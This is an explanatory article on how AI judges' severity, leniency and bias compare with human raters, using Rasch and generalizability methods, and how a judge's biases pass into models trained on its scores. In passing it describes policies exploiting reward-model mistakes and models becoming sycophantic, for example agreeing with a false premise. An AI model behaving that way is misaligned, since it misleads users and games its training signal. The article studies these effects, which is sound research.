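# Severity and leniency of AI judges compared with human raters, and what they do to the models trained on their feedback

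## AI judges in training and the errors that raters make

An AI judge is a language model that grades text, usually written by another language model. It may score an answer, choose the better of two, or accept or reject one. Developers first used such judges to test models, because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Many now also use them in training, where the grades determine which answers a new model learns to give more often, so the model can pick up the judge's habits.

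Human graders have habits too, and testing agencies have long had to deal with them. When two examiners mark the same essays, one may consistently give lower marks. Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological measurement, call that examiner severe and the other lenient. They have methods for measuring the gap and removing it from candidates' results, and since 2025 researchers have applied the same methods to AI judges.

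### How models learn from feedback

A language model is first trained to predict text. Feedback training then pushes it toward answers that a person or another model rates highly. The classic recipe, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), has three steps. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions. They then ask annotators which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. Finally, the model being trained, called the policy, answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy can drift from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and the policy can score well by exploiting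 the reward model's mistakes.

The reward model learns numbers from choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one an annotator will prefer. Equal scores give each answer a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%. Training widens the gap between the answer the annotator chose and the one they rejected. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction, because the differences would stay the same. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and it makes little sense to ask whether the model is generous overall.

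Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a capable language model costs less than a cent. The AI company Anthropic was the first documented to use such AI labels on a large scale, in its Constitutional AI method of 2022. A language model received two answers and a principle from a written list, and picked the answer that fitted the principle better. Its picks replaced human preferences, and the rest of the training method stayed the same. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback is "low-noise and high-bias". This is only a rough guide, since human annotators share biases too, but the particular danger of an AI judge is that it can repeat one error across a whole training run.

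Developers can also skip the reward model and have a judge score the policy's answers directly. In mathematics and programming they often need neither, because a program can check the result, but this is rarely possible for medical questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, guided by a reference answer. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, then graded the policy's answers in one of two ways. In the first, it marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Essential criteria weighed 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric had one criterion of each kind, an answer that missed only the important one would earn 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. In the second, the judge gave a single score from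 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. Other designs combine the two methods. In *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, the judge scores each requirement from 1 to 5 before the scores are weighted.

The choice of judge and the information it is given both affect what the policy learns. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on a judge's scores from 1 to 10 and tested them on HealthBench, which is built from clinical conversations. The model reached 23.9% when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric. Much of the gain probably came from the reference answer the rubric was based on, since a judge that saw only the reference answer produced a model that reached 31.7%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge changed the trained policy even when the rubric stayed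 the same.

Gunjal and colleagues turned the scores into training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in their experiments, and the judge scores them all. The optimiser then computes an advantage for each answer, which determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives the formula as

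$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The answer with 0.4 becomes less likely here. In a group where every other answer scored 0.1, it would have become more likely.

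### Scores, choices and passes

Judges deliver three forms of verdict, and leniency looks different in each.

Severity and leniency are easiest to see in scores on a scale, where a lenient judge gives 4 when others give 3. Scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 are common, with or without a description of what each number means.

A judge that only compares two answers gives no scores for leniency to inflate. In MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, the judge is told to name the better answer or declare a tie, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. If it thinks too well of both answers, its verdict changes only if it favours one kind of answer over another. Some annotators use a finer scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert developers usually reduce it to a winner and a loser before training. Developers can also reduce scores to a winner and a loser.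 UltraFeedback, which introduced a public preference dataset, paired the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one, which discards the level of the ratings.

The last form is pass or fail. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, told their judges to label each trivia answer "correct" or "incorrect". The yes-or-no criteria of a rubric work the same way. A lenient judge here has a low threshold for passing, so it passes wrong answers.

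### Rater effects

Psychometricians use the term "rater effects" for systematic differences in scores that come from the raters rather than from the people or work being rated. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) treats these effects as a threat to how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

Severe raters consistently score the same work lower than other raters do, and lenient raters score it higher. For example, a severe examiner might repeatedly give a 2 to essays that her colleagues give a 3. Eckes (2017) reports in *Rater effects* that researchers generally regard severity and leniency as the most pervasive and damaging rater effect.

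Halo occurs when an examiner gives several marks to one piece of work and the overall impression influences each of them. For example, an elegant essay with thin evidence gets 5 for evidence as well as for style. Similar marks alone are not proof of halo, because good writers are often good at several things. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, defines halo as correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what the true structure of ability explains.

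An examiner with central tendency overuses the middle of the scale. Nearly every essay gets a 3, including the best and the worst, so the marks reflect little of the difference in quality.

Differential severity, or differential rater functioning, is severity that changes with the kind of work, the topic or the person being rated. An examiner may mark essays about politics a point lower than equally good essays about sport. The examiner's average severity across all topics can still look normal.

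All of these definitions need a standard of comparison, and Eckes distinguishes two. Researchers can compare a rater with the other raters, or with benchmark scores that a group of experts has agreed on. The choice matters for AI judges because, if a whole panel of language models is lenient, a judge may be strict compared with the rest of the panel but still lenient compared with human experts.

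The study of these errors goes back at least to 1890, when the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth published a paper on the element of chance in competitive examinations. J. P. Guilford's *Psychometric Methods* (1936) belongs to the tradition that grew up around agreement and reliability. Myford and Wolfe's *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) catalogued rater effects after three-quarters of a century of research. It uses the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the severity of the rater from the quality of the work. The errors are large. Eckes cites a meta-analysis of 79 studies in which raters, and their reactions to particular people, accounted for 37% of the variance in ratings on average. Differences in severity remained after training in several of the studies he reviews, and in one they persisted for three years.

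### What the usual check misses

Developers usually evaluate a judge by having it and human raters grade the same answers, then computing a statistic of agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical literature, lists the usual ones: the share of identical verdicts, several kinds of correlation, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses two. A judge must first reach a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, and then its kappa must fall within the range that humans reach with each other.

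A judge can correlate perfectly with human raters and still be lenient. If humans score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 because the order of the answers and the distances between them are the same. But exact agreement is zero, because the judge scores every answer one point higher than the humans do.

Correlation cannot detect how severe or lenient a rater is overall, because its formula subtracts each rater's mean and so removes any constant the rater adds to every score. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, notes that a judge that is stricter by a constant amount can still correlate highly with human raters while its scores are far from the human scale. Rank correlation also misses this difference, because it uses only the order of the answers.

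Weighted kappa does better, up to a point. In its quadratic form, the usual one for grading scales, it compares the average squared distance between the two raters' scores for the same answer with the distance one would expect if their scores were paired at random:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed squared distance}}{\text{squared distance expected by chance}}$$

In the example, the observed distance is 1. The chance distance is 3.5, the sum of the two raters' variances (1.25 each) and the squared gap between their means (1). Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. Leniency has lowered it from 1, but other faults would lower it too, so a reader cannot tell from kappa alone which fault is present. The table compares the lenient judge with two others that have quite different problems.

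| Judge's scores (humans: 1, 2, 3, 4) | Fault | Exact agreement | Correlation | Weighted kappa | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | one point lenient | 0% | 1.00 | 0.71 | +1 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | central tendency | 50% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | wrong order | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The three judges have similar kappas, but the kappas don't show that one of them could be corrected just by subtracting a point from every score. How much leniency lowers kappa also depends on how widely the answers vary. If humans had given nine answers the scores 1 to 9 and the judge had given them 2 to 10, the same one-point leniency would have left weighted kappa at 0.93, because those scores are more spread out. A judge can therefore have a high kappa on a varied set of answers and still score every one too high.

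Raw agreement also includes matches that occur by chance, and correcting for them can change the result considerably. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calculates that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Raw agreement also does not show whether a judge's errors are too strict or too lenient. If a pass-or-fail judge agrees with humans on 85% of answers and its only mistakes are accepting wrong ones, it raises the pass rate by 15 percentage points. Thakur and colleagues found judges with high agreement whose scores for the models under test were 10 to 20 points off the human ones. They also observed that a judge resembling "a very strict teacher" could get the scores wrong and still rank the models correctly. A correct ranking may be enough for a leaderboard, but not where the score itself matters, such as when a developer keeps only answers above a fixed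 mark.

A judge's correlation with human scores doesn't show how severe it is. In Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, twelve AI judges had nearly the same correlation with human scores, yet their severity differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) similarly concludes that correlation and two measures of agreement, kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, give "limited insight into the source of disagreement" between judges and people.

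Severity is a common fault of AI judges, but low agreement can also mean that they rank the answers differently. Comparing two statistics can separate these causes. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judge models grade 200 samples and computed both alpha, which depends on the absolute scores, and rank correlation, which depends only on their order. If the judges had differed only in severity, alpha would have been low and rank correlation high. The two were nearly identical, so the judges disagreed about which answers were better rather than how strictly to grade them.

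The most direct remedy is to report the mean error with its sign, as *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) does alongside weighted kappa. In the table, the signed mean error immediately shows which judge is lenient. But a judge that scores poems a point too high and computer code a point too low has a mean error of zero on an even mixture of the two.

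### From lenient graders to flattering models

Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering a user's belief or work beyond what accuracy or sound judgment supports. A model is sycophantic if it praises a hopeless business plan because the author seems proud of it, or if it drops a correct answer when the user objects. People who collect preference data are familiar with the worry that feedback might encourage this. Lambert credits the AI researcher John Schulman with asking whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. People may well reward the answer that agrees with them.

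A lenient judge, meaning one whose scores are too high overall, does not necessarily make a model more likely to flatter its users. If the judge gave every answer an extra point, including the blunt ones, training on its scores would have no obvious tendency to favor flattery. A judge that is severe overall could still encourage flattery if it were lenient towards answers that praise the user.

If an overly generous judge does teach a model to flatter, the cause might be the general level of its scores or the particular answers it favours, and the remedy depends on which. The language-testing scholar T. F. McNamara, whom Eckes quotes, advised in 1996 that training should aim to make human raters consistent, and that testers should accept the stable differences between them as "a fact of life" and compensate for them in some way. Such an adjustment suits a judge that scores every answer a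 point too high. It is much less clear whether it would correct a judge that gives inflated scores mainly to flattering answers.

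## How psychometrics separates the rater from the work

A rater's average mark is a poor guide to severity, because raters rarely mark the same work. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Eckes analysed the marks, on a scale from 2 to 5, that 18 raters gave to essays in TestDaF, a German language exam for foreign students. Rater 14 and Rater 10 look equally strict, with average marks of 3.45 and 3.48, but Rater 14 had received better essays. Eckes estimated that on essays of average quality, Rater 14 would give 3.15 and Rater 10 would give 3.94.

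To make that adjustment, Eckes had to know how good the essays were, but the only evidence was marks from raters of unknown severity. The many-facet Rasch model deals with this by estimating the quality of all the essays and the severity of all the raters at the same time.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for tests with right and wrong answers. John Linacre extended it to raters in 1989, and Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) applied it to an examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope.

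The simplest case is a rater who can only pass or fail a piece of work:

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{pass}}}{P_{\text{fail}}} = \theta - \beta - \alpha$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the work, $\beta$ the difficulty of the criterion and $\alpha$ the severity of the rater. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a pass, measured in logits. A pass has a 50% chance at 0 logits, 73% at 1 logit and 88% at 2 logits. Because quality, difficulty and severity are on the same scale, an extra logit of severity cancels an extra logit of quality.

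With more than two marks, the model treats the scale as a series of steps and applies the same idea to each:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \beta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability of mark $k$, and the threshold $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of getting mark $k$ rather than the mark below it. A scale from 1 to 4 has three thresholds. In the basic version, all raters and criteria share the same thresholds.

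Suppose the thresholds are −1, 0 and 1, the criterion has difficulty 0, and a lenient rater with severity −0.5 marks work of quality 1. The log-odds of the three steps are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Mark 1 has a weight of 1, and each higher mark's weight is the previous mark's weight multiplied by the odds of the step between them. The weights for marks 1 to 4 are 1, 12.2, 54.6 and 90.0, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.6%, 7.7%, 34.6% and 57.0%. The average mark is 3.48. A severe rater with severity +0.5 has log-odds of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 and gives the same work 2.88 on average.

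| Quality of the work | Average mark, lenient rater (−0.5) | Average mark, severe rater (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 3.48 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 3.79 | 3.48 |
| 3 | 3.92 | 3.79 |

The two raters are one logit apart in every row, so the severe rater always gives the mark the lenient one would give to work one logit worse. The gap in marks, however, shrinks from about three quarters of a point at quality 0 to 0.13 at quality 3, because the lenient rater can't give more than 4. The signed mean error of an AI judge therefore depends on the answers as well as on the judge. If the policy's answers improve during training, a lenient judge's scores may move closer to human scores even though its severity hasn't changed.

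In the TestDaF data, the raters' estimated severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits. Analysts often summarise such a spread with the "reliability of rater separation", which was 0.98 here. Despite the name, a value near 1 means that the raters reliably differ in severity, not that they agree.

Analysts can convert the estimates back into marks by calculating the mark a rater of average severity would have given. This "fair average" can differ a good deal from the actual result. In the histotechnology examination, which had a maximum of 45 points, Linacre and colleagues found that a candidate with 25 points had slightly higher estimated ability than one with 33, because the first had drawn stricter judges. For TestDaF, according to the Council of Europe chapter, fair averages would have put 53 candidates, about one in six, at a different level.

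### Residuals and fit

For every mark $x$ the model also gives an expected mark $e$ and a variance $w$, which measures how far marks should scatter around it. The standardised residual is

$$z = \frac{x - e}{\sqrt{w}}$$

In the worked example, the severe rater's marks for work of quality 1 have a mean of 2.88 and a standard deviation of 0.86. If that rater gives the work a 1, the residual is about −2.2. Analysts regard residuals beyond ±2 as surprising and expect no more than about 5% of all residuals to be that large.

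Two fit statistics condense a rater's $N$ residuals into one number:

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum z^2 \qquad\qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum w z^2}{\sum w}$$

Infit and outfit should both be near 1. Higher values mean that the rater is more erratic than the model predicts, and lower values mean that the marks are too predictable. The two statistics differ in how much a rare, large error affects them. Suppose the lenient rater gives a 1 to work of quality 3. The model predicts so little scatter for that rating that $z$ is about −10. Among 100 otherwise ordinary ratings, this mark would raise outfit from 1 to about 2.1. Infit gives more weight to ratings where the model predicts more scatter, so it would rise only to about 1.12 if the other ratings had a variance of 0.73. Linacre suggested accepting values from 0.5 to 1.5, while other researchers prefer about 0.7 to 1.3.

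Misfit differs from severity. The most lenient of the TestDaF raters had an infit of 0.94, so a single severity figure described that rater's marks well. A rater with poor fit may have the same average severity, but subtracting that average would correct individual marks much less reliably.

### Central tendency, halo and differential severity

The basic model describes each rater only by severity. To look for central tendency, researchers can give each rater separate thresholds. The wider the spacing, the more the rater uses the middle marks. With thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, a rater of average severity gives work of quality 2 the top mark 70% of the time. With thresholds at −3, 0 and 3, that falls to 24%, and most such work gets the second-highest mark. For work of quality −2, the chance of the bottom mark also falls from 70% to 24%. A rater with central tendency can therefore look severe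 on good work and lenient on bad work, so a developer who tests a judge only on weak answers could mistake central tendency for leniency.

*Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments* (Jin and Eckes, 2022) uses the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds to measure central tendency, with larger values indicating more of it. The direction is easy to get wrong because wide spacing can also be seen as a strength. The Council of Europe chapter, for example, treats well-separated thresholds as a sign that a scale sorts candidates properly. Wide spacing points to central tendency when one rater's thresholds are further apart than those of other raters using the same scale.

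An alternative is to multiply the shared thresholds by a weight $\omega_j$ for each rater. A weight of 3 turns thresholds of −1, 0 and 1 into −3, 0 and 3. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, estimated these weights for two sets of TestDaF essays. Severity and central tendency were moderately correlated in one set and uncorrelated in the other, so a measure of severity cannot also serve as a measure of central tendency. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* lets severity differ from one boundary of the scale to the next. Its simulation and real data showed that such differences can change who passes.

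Researchers used to treat low infit as a sign of central tendency, reasoning that a rater who always gives middling marks is too predictable. Jin and Eckes's simulations showed that this can fail badly when criteria differ in difficulty. A rater who gives the same mark on an easy criterion and a hard one departs from the model's expected marks, which can push infit above 1. Their better alternative was the correlation between a rater's residuals and the expected marks. It is negative under central tendency because good work gets lower marks than expected and poor work gets higher ones.

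One way to test for halo is to look for correlated residuals, because similar marks alone do not prove it. Once the model has accounted for essay quality, criterion difficulty and rater severity, an unexpectedly high mark for style should not make an unexpectedly high mark for evidence more likely. If it does, something else connects the two marks. Sunkavalli correlates the standardised residuals for each pair of five essay criteria and averages the correlations. Genuine overlap between criteria can also raise this average, so zero is not a fair benchmark, and Sunkavalli compares the average with the same statistic for trained human raters.

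Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, instead build halo into the model. They sort raters into two classes. Normal raters apply a separate standard to each criterion, and halo raters apply one general standard to all of them:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha_j - (1-x_j)(\beta_i + \tau_{ik}) - x_j(\beta^* + \tau_k^*)$$

Here $x_j$ is 0 for a normal rater and 1 for a halo rater, and the starred terms are the difficulty and thresholds of the general standard. With the thresholds from the worked example and an essay of quality 0, a normal rater of average severity gives an average score of 3.22 on an easy criterion of difficulty −1 and 1.78 on a hard one of difficulty 1. A halo rater averages 2.5 on both.

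This works well on simulated data, where Jin and Chiu put more than 99% of raters in the right class. The results were less clear when Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, applied the model to two TestDaF examinations. Three of 12 raters appeared to show halo in one examination, and none of the 18 in the other could be confidently classed as showing it. The halo model also fitted the marks no better than the ordinary model. Eckes and Jin point out that the raters had marked few essays and that many criteria were similar in difficulty, which makes the two classes hard to tell apart.

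Jin and Chiu's model also defines halo narrowly. A rater might let an essay's elegance raise its marks on every criterion while still giving a lower mark on the hard criterion than on the easy one. The model could classify that rater as normal, though correlated residuals might reveal the halo effect. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same judge without either being faulty.

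For differential severity, analysts add an interaction term to the basic formula:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \beta - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \phi_{jg}$$

Here $\phi_{jg}$ is the extra severity of rater $j$ toward group $g$. Suppose a judge has an overall severity of 0, but a $\phi$ of −0.5 for flattering answers and +0.5 for blunt ones. It would give a flattering answer of quality 1 an average of 3.48 and an equally good blunt answer 2.88, the same marks that the lenient and severe raters gave in the worked example.

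Analysts usually estimate the basic model first, hold its values fixed and then estimate the interactions. They divide each interaction by its standard error and look more closely at values beyond ±2. The Council of Europe chapter reports that 10 of 54 combinations of rater and criterion in the TestDaF data fell outside that range, so some raters were strict on one criterion and generous on another. No rater treated men's and women's essays significantly differently. When analysts test many combinations, some will fall outside the range by chance, so they should adjust for the number of tests.

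Interaction terms cannot reveal a bias that the whole panel shares. In the same data, women's essays scored 0.66 logits higher than men's. Eckes accepted the difference as real because it agreed with earlier research on verbal ability, but the marks alone could not have ruled out a shared bias in women's favour. This is a serious problem for studying sycophancy, because if every judge overrates flattering answers by the same amount, the statistical model will estimate that those answers are better. Researchers need evidence of quality from outside the panel to detect the bias.

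### Overlap and anchoring

The model can separate severity from quality only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one judge marks all the poems and another marks all the computer code, lower marks for code could mean that the code is worse or that its judge is stricter. Linacre and colleagues avoided this problem in the histotechnology examination by dividing its 15 tasks into three groups and giving each candidate a different judge for each group. They rotated the judges so that the combinations kept changing and each judge marked all 15 tasks across different candidates.

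Analysts can compare the severity of two raters who never marked the same work, as long as a chain of shared work connects them. Two raters normally marked each TestDaF essay. Rater 06 also marked two of the essays marked by each of the other 17 raters, and those 34 extra readings linked all the raters. The Council of Europe chapter shows that without Rater 06, the others would have formed three unconnected groups. Analysts could then have compared severity within each group, but not between groups.

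AI judges can easily be compared with each other, because each one can mark every answer. Linking them to human raters is harder, and without that link the severity scale has no fixed zero. Adding one logit to every answer's quality and every judge's severity leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore usually set the panel's average severity to zero, so each judge's figure shows only how severe it is relative to the panel.

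Anchoring supplies the missing reference point by expressing a judge's severity as its distance from the human scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) first analysed human ratings of hate speech in social media comments. They then fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from that analysis, and estimated only the severity and thresholds of language models that had rated the same comments. In the worked example, if human marks put a set of answers at quality 1 and a judge gives them 3.48 on average, the judge's severity is −0.5.

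Anchoring the difficulties this way assumes that the criteria have the same relative difficulty for the judge as for people. Analysts can test this assumption with interaction terms between judge and criterion, and 30 of Sachdeva and Boudol's 90 terms differed significantly from zero. When a judge's severity varies by criterion, subtracting a single average will overcorrect some criteria and undercorrect others.

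### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory asks how much of the variation in marks comes from the work and how much from the raters. When every rater marks every piece of work once, the variance of the marks has three parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{work}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$$

The rater part reflects differences in overall severity. The rest contains disagreements about particular pieces of work, together with random error.

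Suppose the three parts are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If a single rater marks all the work and only the ranking matters, that rater's severity affects everyone equally and drops out of the calculation. The reliability is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. If the marks themselves matter, severity counts as error, and the figure, now called dependability, is 0.6/1.0, or 0.60. Averaging over four raters would divide both error parts by four, and the same calculation then gives a reliability of 0.92 and a dependability of 0.86.

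Calling one AI judge four times is not equivalent to using four different judges, because repeated calls average out the judge's random variation but leave its severity unchanged. Sunkavalli's dependability for repeated calls to a judge measures how well the score would reproduce, which Sunkavalli defines as "consistency, not correctness". A lenient judge can therefore have a dependability near 1.

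The theory helps developers decide whether to spend money on more judges or more calls. In Sunkavalli's study, differences between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, second only to differences between essays. But a variance component describes the panel as a whole. To find out which judge is lenient, or to adjust a particular answer's score, an analyst needs an estimate of each judge's severity, such as the one the Rasch model provides.

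### Must the data fit the model?

The basic Rasch model allows raters to differ in severity but not in consistency, meaning how sharply their marks respond to differences in quality. More general models add a consistency parameter $a_j$ for each rater:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = a_j(\theta - \beta - \alpha_j - \tau_k)$$

Many psychometricians in the Rasch tradition reject this refinement. They hold that data must fit the model to count as measurement, and that an analyst should not loosen the model to suit the data.

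Proponents of the Rasch model, which treats raters as equally consistent, prefer it mainly because it makes comparisons between raters independent of the work. For any piece of work, subtracting the severe rater's log-odds from the lenient rater's leaves only the difference in severity, because quality, difficulty and threshold cancel out. They don't cancel out if the raters differ in consistency. For example, two pass-or-fail raters might both have severity 0, but one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. On a criterion of difficulty 0, the first passes work of quality 2 with 88% probability and the second with 73%, so the less consistent rater looks stricter. For work of quality −2, the probabilities are 12% and 27%, so the same rater looks more lenient. Which rater is more lenient overall therefore depends on the work they mark.

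Sachdeva and Boudol treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured. On some of their questions, the thresholds came out in the wrong order, so a higher answer on the scale was easier to reach than the one below it, even though the language models agreed well with each other. They recommend merging answer options in such cases. A more flexible statistical model might have fit the irregular answers, and the faulty scale might have stayed in use.

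There are also practical reasons to use the same thresholds for every judge. When Linacre and colleagues gave each judge personal thresholds, the judges' fit improved but the ranking of candidates hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. They objected that personal thresholds make the results less general, because an analyst must estimate each new judge's thresholds as well as their severity. Personal thresholds also require more data. The Council of Europe chapter cites a minimum of about 30 observations for each rater or criterion and 10 for each mark on the scale, which is much harder to reach when every rater has separate thresholds.

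The case for general models is that raters do differ in these ways. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) say it may be unrealistic to assume that raters are equally consistent, and they allow both raters and criteria to vary in how well they discriminate between better and worse work. They also let a rater be unusually harsh or generous toward one person. Their model includes the order of rating, since a mediocre essay may seem worse after an excellent one, and raters may discriminate better or worse as they learn or tire. If such effects exist, a model that omits them may attribute them to the quality of the work.

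Simulations by Jin and Wang, whose centrality weight Eckes and Jin adopted, give this argument some support. Ignoring differences in raters' central tendency biased the estimates, while using the richer model when raters did not differ in this way did little harm. The practical effect may still be modest. Eckes and Jin found that adding the weight moved the 307 candidates in one TestDaF data set by an average of about four ranks.

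Another objection to the ordinary Rasch model is that it counts each new rating of an essay as fresh evidence of the writer's ability, so enough raters could make the estimate almost perfectly precise even though the writer produced only one essay. Hierarchical rater models avoid this by adding a level for the work's "true" category, which they model separately, as *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes. More ratings can then settle which category the essay belongs in, but not how well its author usually writes. Similarly, having a hundred judges score a single answer from a model can't settle how well the model usually answers.

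The two sides disagree less about drift than this suggests. Analysts can add time to a Rasch model as another facet, with a rater-by-time interaction that shows whether a judge has become more lenient. The centrality weight is also a fairly mild extension, because it multiplies only the thresholds and not the quality term. The main disagreement is over unequal consistency, which no added severity term can fully represent.

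If an AI judge fits the simple model well, that model is enough to estimate the judge's offset and remove it. If the fit is poor, neither side would recommend subtracting a single severity figure. The Rasch analyst would look for the fault in the judge or the rubric, and the general modeller would estimate more parameters. The Rasch requirement is especially relevant in training, because the policy's answers change while developers may keep using a correction they estimated at the start. That correction remains valid only if the judge is equally severe on the new answers, and developers need people to mark some of those answers to check this.

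## What a grader's leniency can and cannot do to training, in theory

Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. It isn't, so a good answer corrects the premise. A model writes four answers, two that correct the user and two that agree. An accurate judge gives the corrections 4 and 3 and the agreeing answers 3 and 2. The table compares this judge with three lenient ones. The figures in brackets are the advantages GRPO, the group-relative method, computes from the scores. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

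| Judge | Better correction | Weaker correction | Better agreeing answer | Weaker agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4 (1.41) | 3 (0) | 3 (0) | 2 (−1.41) |
| Adds 1 to every score | 5 (1.41) | 4 (0) | 4 (0) | 3 (−1.41) |
| Adds 2 to every score, up to a maximum of 5 | 5 (0.58) | 5 (0.58) | 5 (0.58) | 4 (−1.73) |
| Adds 2 to agreeing answers only | 4 (0) | 3 (−1.41) | 5 (1.41) | 4 (0) |

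Adding one point to every score doesn't affect training. If every score goes up by two points but is capped at 5, the better agreeing answer ties with both corrections, so training now encourages all three. If only the agreeing answers get the two points, one of them gets the highest score, and training discourages the weaker correction most.

A judge can have this last effect without being lenient on average. Adding two points to the agreeing answers gives a mean error of +1, taking two points off the corrections gives −1, and adding one point to the agreeing answers while taking one off the corrections gives 0. All three produce the same advantages, so they have the same effect on the model.

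### Why a constant offset cancels

In pairwise comparison, only the difference between two answers' scores matters. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, proves that predicted preferences stay the same when all answers to a prompt have their scores raised or lowered by the same amount, even if that amount varies by prompt. This holds for both pairs and longer rankings. A judge can therefore be two points stricter on politics than on sport without affecting the result, as long as each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Differences in severity matter only when they apply to answers to the same prompt, as when a judge prefers answers that agree with the user to answers that correct them.

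The same cancellation occurs when training maximises a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the starting model, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies both $Z$ and each numerator by $e^{\beta c}$, so the policy stays the same.

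If the starting model is equally likely to give each of the four answers, it agrees with the user half the time. With $\beta = 1$, training on the accurate judge's scores lowers that rate to 27%, whether or not a point is added to every score. The rate falls only to 41% with the judge that has the maximum of 5, and rises to 73% with the judge that favours agreement.

In GRPO, an extra point on every score also raises the group's mean by a point, so subtracting the mean removes it. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training models that work with images, proves that the advantages stay the same under any shift and any positive rescaling of a group's rewards, even if these differ between groups. (The small constant in the denominator makes this slightly inexact for rescaling.)

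Simpler methods that multiply each answer's reward directly into the update behave the same way on average. A constant reward pushes up the probability of whatever the model writes. Because probabilities must sum to one, these pushes cancel over many answers, but they add noise. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer reduces this noise without changing the average update.

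### Where the absolute level still matters

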